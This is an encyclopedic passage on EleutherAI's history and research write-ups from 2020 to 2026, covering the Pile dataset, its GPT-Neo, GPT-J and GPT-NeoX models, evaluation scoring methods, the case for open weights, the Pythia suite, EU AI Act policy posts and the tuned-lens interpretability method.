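# The EleutherAI blog and its research write-ups, 2020 to 2026

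## From a chat server to a 20-billion-parameter model, 2020 to early 2022

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that builds and studies language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted a public replica of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had just unveiled. Within two years they had released a large text collection, four models and a testing tool that much of the field still uses. The group became an institute in early 2023. By its own count, it now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators.

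The blog carries the less formal part of this work. EleutherAI sorts the posts under eight headings, and in 2026 there were twelve research notes, six announcements, four "meta" posts, two each of investigations, releases and policy pieces, one article and one contributor profile. The people who did the work write the posts. An announcement on the group's approach to alignment has one author, and another on a mathematics model has nine. Research notes can be very short and can report disappointing results. In one, a member took a finished model and trained it further on every test task that came with training examples, expecting the new version to do much better than the old one. By eye, neither version looked clearly better.

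The institute's main website has separate pages for news and for papers. An entry on the papers page, such as the one for *GPT-NeoX-20B*, gives the abstract, while the blog also includes findings that were never turned into papers. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) gave one reason for posting such findings. They explained that the group discusses its research in public, so outsiders can publish its ideas without credit, and a blog post helps to correct the record. The blog is still an incomplete archive, because some of the main results from these years appear only in papers, in notes attached to code, or on a member's own site.

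A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. A model with "20B" in its name has 20 billion parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A model assigns a probability to any text. Because that probability is usually tiny, researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability, which is closer to zero for more likely text. In a zero-shot test the model is given only the question, and in a five-shot test it is first given five solved examples.

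### A server for people without access to GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and let customers query the model through a commercial interface. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) traced its beginnings to a half-joking exchange on a Discord server run by Shawn Presser. Connor Leahy had come across a paper that made training very large models look almost possible, and he still had free access to Google's TPUs, chips designed for machine learning, from earlier work on GPT-2. A few people decided to try, though they did not expect to get very far.

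After filling their host's channels with the subject, they opened their own server, first called LibreAI and soon renamed EleutherAI, after *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek word for liberty. The organisation names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. According to Phang and colleagues, most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join, almost every channel was open, and there was no formal membership. The group wanted a model of GPT-3's class that outsiders could use and scrutinise, so that its dangers would not stay hidden. Phang and colleagues conceded that unpaid volunteers lose interest, deliver late or never deliver.

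### The Pile

Replicating GPT-3 required training text, but OpenAI had published neither its dataset nor much detail about it. The usual source was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages going back to 2008. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) objected to relying on it because raw web text varies so much in quality that it needs careful extraction and filtering. They also cited earlier research suggesting that models trained on a diverse mixture of text generalise better, partly because large models can learn a new field from fairly little text.

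So the volunteers spent months scraping, converting and cleaning. The paper went online on New Year's Day 2021 and described 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources, 14 of them newly built datasets. The largest sources, with Wikipedia for comparison, were these:

| Source | Raw size | Share of the mixture | Times read in one full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (filtered web pages) | 227 GiB | 18.1% | 1 |
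| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90 GiB | 14.4% | 2 |
| Books3 (books) | 101 GiB | 12.1% | 1.5 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users upvoted) | 63 GiB | 10.0% | 2 |
| Scientific preprints | 56 GiB | 9.0% | 2 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 95 GiB | 7.6% | 1 |
| English Wikipedia | 6 GiB | 1.5% | 3 |

The shares do not follow the sizes because the team repeated the sources it rated more highly, as the last column shows. This repetition brought one full cycle to about 1,254 GiB. The remaining sources included court opinions, patents, film subtitles, chat logs and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. The mixture still included web pages, but the team extracted their text from the original HTML instead of using the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, and got cleaner results. Books3 came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and later drew the Pile into a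 copyright dispute.

To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained models of GPT-2's size on it, on raw Common Crawl and on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. The model trained on the Pile predicted text from each of the Pile's 22 components better than the other two did, which is roughly what one would expect because it had been trained on the same kind of text. Its improvement on outside benchmarks is better evidence that the Pile's mixture of text is useful.

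EleutherAI measured prediction in bits per byte. It multiplied the average loss per token (the negative log-probability) by the number of tokens, then divided by the number of bytes in the text and by the natural logarithm of 2. Two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so their per-token losses can't be compared. The group later faced the same problem when scoring multiple-choice tests.

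### Four models in eleven months

| Model | Weights public | Chips | Code | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | March 2021 | Google TPUs | Mesh TensorFlow | about 380 billion and 420 billion |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | Google TPU v3-256 pod | Mesh Transformer JAX | 402 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs | GPT-NeoX | 400 billion, or about 472 billion |

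**GPT-Neo** ran on idle TPUs from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends chips to researchers who agree to share their results, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about*. To use the TPUs, EleutherAI had to work with Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library for splitting a model across many chips. Members' messages from the time are mostly complaints about its documentation and crashes. The token counts in the table come from EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B* model card and, for the smaller model, from a listing by the software vendor PromptLayer, which is weaker evidence.

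According to the project description on SourceForge, the code could technically run a training step on a model of more than 200 billion parameters, but very inefficiently. That ruled it out for training a full GPT-3. The group considered the two finished models practice and left them on hard drives for months. It released them on 21 March 2021, and the response surprised everyone, with more than 100,000 downloads by that summer. A later update fixed a bug in how the code loaded documents, which EleutherAI's *Releases* page called "small but significant".

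It is hard to tell how closely GPT-Neo matched GPT-3. The group ran its own tests on both families and warned in the same project description that some of its GPT-3 scores differed from those OpenAI had published. Aran Komatsuzaki, who planned the next model, GPT-J, wrote that GPT-Neo trailed GPT-3 models of the same size by more than GPT-J did.

GPT-J-6B was largely the work of two people. Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments, while Komatsuzaki proposed the project, chose the configuration and wrote it up. He published the post on his own blog, not EleutherAI's (InfoQ, 2021). The new code used JAX, a Google library that caused far less trouble than Mesh TensorFlow. Komatsuzaki reported that the 6-billion-parameter model processed 151,000 tokens per second, slightly faster than the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on the same hardware. Training took about five weeks. According to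 EleutherAI's model card, the model was trained on 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps.

The 20B model kept two earlier changes to GPT-3's design. Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its vectors, so that the attention between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Each layer also computes its two main parts, attention and the feed-forward network, in parallel instead of one after the other, which reduces communication between chips.

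Komatsuzaki rated GPT-J about equal to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. Scores that EleutherAI published eight months later mostly support this. GPT-J averaged 45.8% across seven language tasks, while Curie, the OpenAI model that EleutherAI took to be the 6.7B version, averaged 48.6%. Nearly all of that gap comes from one sentence-completion test, HellaSwag. On the other six tasks, GPT-J averaged 47.3% and Curie 47.6%. However, the model card on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, included a warning that scores from different sources might not be comparable and that test questions might have slipped into the training data.

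The post included examples of the model's failures. When asked to prove that every cyclic group is abelian, GPT-J produced a proof containing the line "Note that G is an abelian group", which is what it was supposed to prove. It also generated the false statement that geese can fly 1,000 miles per hour. In Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021), Jack Clark found it mysterious that Google was supplying computing power for these replicas without really acknowledging it.

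The volunteers had been waiting to build GPT-NeoX-20B. The day after the Pile appeared, they had announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave would lend them GPUs, the graphics processors on which most laboratories train models, and the group would publish the weights and thank the company prominently. Neither side paid the other. A worldwide GPU shortage then delayed the hardware for most of 2021.

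The cluster that finally arrived had twelve servers with eight A100s each, and the members needed two weeks of trial and error to make its networking perform. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, they had forgotten to plan storage for checkpoints in their hurry to start, and the disk was too small to keep every one, as they wanted. They decided it was safest to leave the run alone and occasionally move files to slower storage by hand. More than once, nobody remembered to do this, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

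The code contained another slip. Each layer should have normalised its input once and fed the result to both of its parts:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x))

The program instead learned a separate normalisation for the second part:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

Training had gone too far to restart by the time anyone noticed this. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report that they later ran small-scale experiments and found no difference in performance. They couldn't search properly for the best settings at this size, so they chose a learning rate between those of two GPT-3 models. They thought it almost certain that their settings were no longer optimal.

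The team planned to stop after one pass through the Pile, about 300 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI had used for GPT-3. But the loss was still falling at that point and benchmark scores were still rising. They started a second pass to see what would happen, and the model kept improving on text it had not trained on. They stopped in late January 2022, after 400 billion tokens according to the blog. The paper gives 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, which comes to about 472 billion, and neither source explains the difference.

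A few months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued that most large models had been trained on too little text for their size, and that the best use of a given computing budget is around 20 tokens per parameter. The blog's figure for GPT-NeoX-20B matches that ratio exactly, and EleutherAI described it as accidentally the first "chinchilla-optimal" model. The smaller models were already well above that ratio, with GPT-J at 67 tokens per parameter and GPT-Neo 2.7B at about 155.

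EleutherAI's *Announcing GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) compared the model with DaVinci, the largest version of GPT-3, and FairSeq 13B, the strongest other public model. GPT-NeoX-20B averaged 49.3% on the seven language tasks, compared with 50.4% for FairSeq and 54.0% for DaVinci. On four-option questions of factual knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, it scored 29.0% and DaVinci scored 33.4%. GPT-NeoX-20B therefore performed worse than DaVinci, which had nearly nine times as many parameters, and seemed slightly worse at ordinary language tasks than FairSeq, which was two-thirds its size.

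That second impression was wrong. The team had split the model's weights into shards on different GPUs for training, then merged them to make the model easier to use, and a bug in the merging code damaged the model. For the paper, Black and colleagues tested the unmerged version against FairSeq 13B on 32 evaluations. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher on 22, lower on four and within the margin of error on six. People kept asking why the model had disappointed.

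The retrospective overcorrects slightly, though, by calling it untrue that GPT-NeoX-20B was inferior on LAMBADA (a test of predicting a passage's last word) and HellaSwag. The announcement's table already showed the model ahead on LAMBADA. But in the paper, which used the undamaged weights, it still scored four standard deviations below FairSeq on HellaSwag, a weakness Black and colleagues called largely inexplicable.

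Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-NeoX-20B's average score by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for FairSeq 13B. It also beat FairSeq and GPT-3 models of similar size at arithmetic, probably because the Pile contains so much mathematics. Black and colleagues warned against taking this as evidence of better reasoning, since other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that occurred most often in the Pile.

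In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model of its kind with public weights. By the end of that year, it was tied for sixth. It is now of historical interest, since Mistral-7B, a French model from 2023 with about a third of the parameters, scores far higher on the tests below.

### Marking the tests

To compare their models with GPT-3, the volunteers had to write the tests as runnable code. This code became the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs many benchmarks on many models through one interface. Most of the early tests were multiple choice, since free-form answers are hard to grade automatically because the same idea can be worded in many ways. The harness appends each candidate answer to the question in turn and measures the log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. It counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice.

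Each extra token makes a text less likely, so longer answers to multiple-choice questions are at a disadvantage. EleutherAI's 2021 research note *Multiple Choice Normalization in LM Evaluation* describes four ways to handle this, and the choice between them can change which answer scores higher. As an invented example, suppose answer A has 2 tokens, 8 bytes and a log-probability of −4, while answer B has 6 tokens, 30 bytes and a log-probability of −9. Without the question, their log-probabilities are −10 and −12.

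| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | −4 | −9 | A |
| Divided by number of tokens | −4 / 2 = −2 | −9 / 6 = −1.5 | B |
| Divided by number of bytes | −4 / 8 = −0.5 | −9 / 30 = −0.3 | B |
| Minus the log-probability without the question | −4 − (−10) = 6 | −9 − (−12) = 3 | A |

For most of GPT-3's tests, OpenAI had divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. The harness leaves that score out, because two models that assign identical probabilities to every text would get different scores if they split the text into tokens differently. It reports the raw version as "acc" and the per-byte version as "acc_norm". The last method measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, which removes the advantage of common phrases but requires an extra run of the model. OpenAI used it on three benchmarks, and the only apparent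 reason, according to the note, was that it improved the scores there.

While working on the 20B model, EleutherAI found a larger effect from how answers to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, are scored. MMLU labels its options A to D, and the recommended method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four letters. The group instead compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" rather than "C", and scores rose sharply. EleutherAI's second retrospective said the difference was about as large as that from scaling from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. It gave no figures, but in the announcement's table that increase in size, from Curie to DaVinci, raises scores on these questions by about six percentage points.

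Later measurements confirm the sensitivity but complicate the advice. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It got 72.4% when scored on the answer text and 26.5% when scored on letters, about what guessing would give. The gap was much smaller on MMLU, with 24.5% for letters and 27.6% for a hybrid format. Newer models do better with letters. On the harder ARC questions, Mistral-7B got 50.1% by answer text and 72.4% by letter. GPT-NeoX-20B had not learned to follow the letter format. Biderman and colleagues observed that if that format had been standard in 2020, EleutherAI might well have concluded that the Pile was worthless and wasted a great deal of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

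The harness has stayed in use longer than the models it was built to test. Hugging Face used it to run its Open LLM Leaderboard, for a time the best-known ranking of open models, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explained. A drawback of that success was that some developers then fine-tuned their models to fit the leaderboard's exact answer format. In 2026 EleutherAI calls the harness the standard tool for measuring open models. In their paper, revised in May 2026, Biderman and colleagues describe a narrower role, in which the user chooses the benchmark and the harness supplies a careful default for running it, including error estimates. The harness's original method does not work with every model, because many commercial interfaces do not provide log-probabilities. Testers then have to let the model write out an answer and extract the choice from the text,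 which makes the scores noisier.

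## The case for open models, the institute and Pythia, 2021 to 2024

When EleutherAI gave away GPT-Neo in March 2021, most developers of very large models kept theirs private, and some cited the danger of misuse. EleutherAI's volunteers heard the same worry often enough that they answered it on the blog. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021) called AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important, but argued that releasing a model of GPT-3's class would do more good than harm. Much of what the group did over the next three years follows from that argument.

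### The argument for release

EleutherAI's case for open models started with what safety researchers need. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, requires the weights, which GPT-3's customers did not have. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large ones. EleutherAI also thought the first AI to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing language models. GPT-3 had existed for about a year without catastrophe, so models of its size seemed safe enough to study, and it was better to do so before their successors became dangerous.

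Some people in the safety community doubted that EleutherAI worked mainly on safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks from advanced AI, turned down an application from Connor Leahy. One of its grantmakers later explained that EleutherAI's work had looked mostly like capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. The fund was interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

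EleutherAI usually replied that its models were too far behind the leading ones to speed up progress much, and that alignment methods for powerful systems might be impossible to develop without large models to test them on. A critic answered that access also helps careless researchers. The fund's description seems fair for 2021, when most of the group's visible output was data, training code and models. That mix later changed, and Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

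The essay's boldest claim was that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that a fairly simple design worked if it was big enough. EleutherAI argued that if volunteers with donated computing power could copy that design, well-funded organisations certainly could, and listed six large models from American, Chinese and Korean developers as evidence that they were already doing so. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and thought that keeping the technology from them was futile.

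EleutherAI gave no calculation for the first figure. One outside estimate of how GPT-3-like models spread allows a rough check:

| If OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived earlier by | two months | one to six months |
| OPT-175B, Meta's full-size replica of GPT-3, would have arrived earlier by | two weeks | one to six weeks |

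The same analysis estimated that the training settings OpenAI published were worth about 8% of a replicator's computing costs. It also estimated, with 90% confidence, that code released long after the original model, as EleutherAI's was, would speed up the leading laboratories by no more than a month. These are one researcher's judgements, but they support EleutherAI's claim that it did little to help the leaders, though they fit less well with the 99% figure. A public model of GPT-3's full size took about two years to appear even with the paper available, so keeping the code, data and weights private probably slowed some people down.

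EleutherAI also denied that withholding models would protect public discourse, arguing that troll farms were already cheap and recommendation algorithms already spread disinformation. The essay compared language models to Photoshop, which nobody had banned. It said the scare around them had many of the hallmarks of "security theatre", since a company could put its model behind a paid interface and claim to have contributed to safety. The charge of security theatre was partly unfair. A former Google Research engineer recalled that managers there were genuinely worried about generative models reaching the wrong hands, and that this was the main reason Google had not released LaMDA.

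*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in late 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed their lower cost largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". So open models do help attackers, including ordinary criminals as well as the most dangerous 1%. But attackers also bought illicit access to models that companies had kept behind an interface, which supports EleutherAI's doubts about that kind of protection. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack.

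EleutherAI never argued for releasing everything. It said it would keep a model of truly unprecedented size private, "say one quadrillion parameters" (about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3), because nobody could know what such a system might do. Size has turned out to be a poor basis for deciding which models to withhold, since models far smaller than GPT-3 now outperform it.

More recent critics base their objections on what a model can do. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that once models can give serious help with biological weapons, releasing their weights would cause many deaths in expectation, and would continue to do so until defences such as the screening of DNA orders improved a great deal. EleutherAI's later work on filtering dangerous material out of training data is partly a response to such objections.

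After stepping down, Leahy wrote that the group had never released anything that pushed the frontier forward, and had delayed or withheld several discoveries because of the risk. He has since moved further towards restriction. He led Conjecture, an AI safety company, until 2026 and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI. On the Modern CTO Podcast, he discussed why the safest path with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be to ban it. This is compatible with the limit in the 2021 essay, but harder to reconcile with the essay's view that little can stop well-funded actors from acquiring such technology, because a ban is useful only if governments can stop them.

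Stella Biderman, the institute's executive director, has continued to defend openness. In a 2023 written statement to US senators, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that commercial safety filters are better at making models look safe than at making them safe. She pointed out that open training data lets people find out whether their own writing was used and whether a model is inventing something or repeating it. Companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it does not answer the biological objection, which would hold even if outsiders learned a great deal from the weights.

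### Departures and a new institute

The group that had made this case nearly fell apart in 2022. After GPT-NeoX-20B, it went through a lull so long that members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over, according to its second retrospective. Leahy and Sid Black had left to found Conjecture. Leo Gao and Ben Wang joined OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members experienced in image generation. Each departure reduced activity on the server, which gave the remaining members another reason to work elsewhere.

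Leahy had concluded that nobody can get volunteers to do boring things. Biderman attributed this to EleutherAI teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She turned down the idea of joining a company and spent the summer planning a non-profit. She also started a channel for her own project, which became Pythia, persuaded others to run theirs in public, and helped contributors find money to work part-time. Stability AI provided support.

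EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023, with Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit in charge and Leahy on the board. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. It now has a staff of 15, which suggests a smaller organisation, though the two counts may not cover the same people. EleutherAI now divides its work into open infrastructure, the science of how models learn, and safety, and reports over 200 papers and 100 million model downloads. It says it aims to advance interpretability and alignment research on open models, ensure that the ability to study such models is not restricted to a few companies, and educate people about their capabilities and risks.

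### Pythia

By the end of 2022 several other organisations were releasing large models, so the institute no longer had to train one just to have something to study and could build models for particular experiments instead. Finished weights show only the result of training, so researchers who want to know when a model learned something, or from which text, also need the training data, its order and checkpoints saved during training.

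Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released all of these for models in eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, which made 16 models. Within each set of eight, every model read the same text in the same order, so a difference in data cannot explain why a large model can do something that a small one can't.

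The team saved 154 checkpoints of each model. One is from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are from every thousandth step. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the full run of 143,000 steps covered about 300 billion tokens. Researchers can retrieve the exact data the model was trained on between two neighbouring checkpoints.

This consistency took a lot of compute. In the first version, three of the smaller models had used double the batch size, and the two largest had followed a slightly different learning-rate schedule. The team retrained the whole suite to remove these differences, which brought the total to about 544,000 GPU-hours. It also renamed the models so that the sizes in their names included the parameters that convert tokens into vectors and back. EleutherAI's retrospective still uses the older names and gives the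 range as 19 million to 13 billion. Although the team had put control ahead of performance, the models scored about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

**Memorization.** Several of the researchers expected a model to memorize more of what it read late in training, because it would have had less time to absorb that text into its general picture of language. To test this, they took the first 64 tokens of every training sequence, gave the model the first 32 and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512. If memorization is equally likely throughout training, with an average of λ per batch, the chance of finding n in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution:

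P(n) = λⁿe^(−λ) / n!

The counts for the 12-billion-parameter model fitted this very closely, with and without duplicates in the data. A large drift in the rate would have spread the counts more widely, though a small one might not show up in this test. In practice, a developer cannot stop a model from memorizing private text by moving it to the beginning or end of training. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting such text at the beginning anyway, so that any memorization shows up before the run ends.

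**Term frequency.** GPT-J had done best on the sums that were most common in the Pile, and Pythia made it possible to see when such an effect begins. The team asked each checkpoint to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number had appeared in the text that checkpoint had read. The table compares the most frequent tenth of these numbers with the least frequent tenth, when the prompt included four solved examples. It shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points:

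| Training step | 160M | 1.0B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The small models did badly on all the arithmetic, while the large ones did much better with common numbers than with rare ones. A test on trivia questions showed a similar pattern. The paper describes a "phase change" after 65,000 steps in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, but in this table the gap is already wide at 39,000 steps and keeps growing. Frequency may not explain the whole gap, since common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easier to multiply.

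For the third study, on gender bias, the team repeated the end of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They used four of the models trained on the deduplicated Pile, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They restarted each model from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%.

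The WinoBias benchmark tests whether a model links occupations to the stereotypical pronoun. Stereotyped answers became less common at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. This drop was clearest in the larger models. General language ability barely declined. Because the original and altered runs shared a starting point and all their other text, the altered pronouns are the obvious cause. But the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

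Biderman and colleagues also trained each model only once. They had considered repeating the runs from different random starting points, but estimated that 25 repetitions would cost about $10 million. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained nine more copies at each of five smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing both the initial weights and the order of the data. This brought the total to ten runs per size and added about 7,000 checkpoints.

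Training was largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs had final scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and those two also had spikes in their training loss. But models with similar scores often gave different answers to individual questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of runs ended at about 0.5. The gender-bias scores, including those from CrowS-Pairs, varied a lot between runs, and van der Wal and colleagues attributed this more to poor benchmarks than to real differences in bias. That makes the CrowS-Pairs part of the original study weak evidence. The WinoBias result does not depend on that benchmark, but neither team repeated it with new starting points.

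### Two policy posts in 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU AI Act, which included new duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many uses. EleutherAI responded on its blog that it agreed with much of the draft, including the emphasis on documentation, but objected that the text made no distinction between Google, a non-profit and a hobbyist. The draft would also count each of Pythia's more than 5,000 variants and checkpoints as a separate model, to be documented and tested like a commercial product, and EleutherAI said it could never do such a project again under those rules. The draft also required energy figures, which EleutherAI could not always obtain because it rented its GPUs.

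The institute wrote a joint position paper with Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. The paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, identified the required quality management system as the biggest obstacle, since it assumes a final product and staff who know the law. It also asked who would keep a model's documentation for ten years when its makers were a loose group of volunteers, as EleutherAI had been for nearly three. The coalition made five requests:

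- a clear definition of "AI components"
- confirmation that developing open components together and posting them publicly would not trigger the Act's duties
- an AI Office that worked with open-source developers
- a research exemption that allowed limited testing in real conditions
- requirements in proportion to a model's use and its developer's position

The last request would require every foundation model on the market or in service to meet basic standards for transparency, data and risk assessment, with stricter requirements only for commercial models or those above some threshold. EleutherAI promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish what compliance cost.

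The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that it recognises the value of open source and includes exemptions for it. Article 53 excuses providers of models with open licences and public weights from some of the documentation that others must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. Open providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²², less than 1/400 of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. These rules are close to the tiered system the coalition wanted, although developers can still struggle to tell when the exemptions apply,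 according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*.

The other post was angrier. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to The Decoder's *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies*. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) replied on EleutherAI's blog with *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. They objected mainly that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial service. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's claims, was worth three points out of 100. GPT-4 got 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model.

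They used BLOOM-Z, an open multilingual model, as their test case. It had lost points for not stating who owned its computers, although its paper did state this, and for not reporting how many people used it, which nobody can know about a model that anyone may download. They corrected its score to 85. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which gave them a stake in the result. Still, the missed documents were plain errors, and the problem with counting users doesn't depend on who points it out. They also feared that companies would hire staff to write documents that satisfied the checklist without revealing anything useful.

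The index's creators replied, in correspondence that EleutherAI quoted, that publishing weights earned points on six questions. The critics admitted that they had overlooked one, which specifically awarded a point for full access to the model, and corrected their post. They also noted that GPT-4 had received the other five points even though OpenAI had not released its weights.

Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, asked developers to submit the information themselves. That reduced the risk of missing a document, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. But they kept the same 100 questions, so openness counted for no more than before. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed the questions in the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, adding some on how developers acquire data and monitor how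 their models are used. The average fell to 40.

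## Reading and editing a model's internal states, 2023 to 2025

EleutherAI had argued that outsiders need a model's weights to study how it produces its outputs. From 2023, its researchers developed several methods for this kind of study and often tested them on Pythia. The methods work on activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the hidden state, and every layer adds an update to it.

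### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model normally turns only its last hidden state into a prediction. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied this last step to the hidden states of earlier layers in GPT-2. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, this "logit lens" is:

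LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

The formula skips the updates from all the remaining layers. In GPT-2 the decoded guesses moved fairly steadily towards the final answer, so a reader could watch a prediction take shape. The formula worked badly on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no sensible predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter version. In two other models, the top guess at more than half the layers was often the input token.

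They identified two causes. The skipped updates do not average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the vector. Layers also represent the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with one learned affine map per layer, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The constant b_ℓ makes up for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A_ℓ translates one layer's representation into the last layer's. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, to minimise the average of this divergence:

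D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the probability of token v in the model's final output, q(v) is the probability decoded from layer ℓ, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero only when the two predictions match. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so learning facts about language that the model lacks would not reduce the divergence.

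The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters. It was also much less biased. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens favoured some tokens so heavily that its average predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million parameters, differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.0068 bits.

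A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, can pick up patterns that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but little effect on the model's. This is good evidence that the lens uses information the model relies on, at least in a small model.

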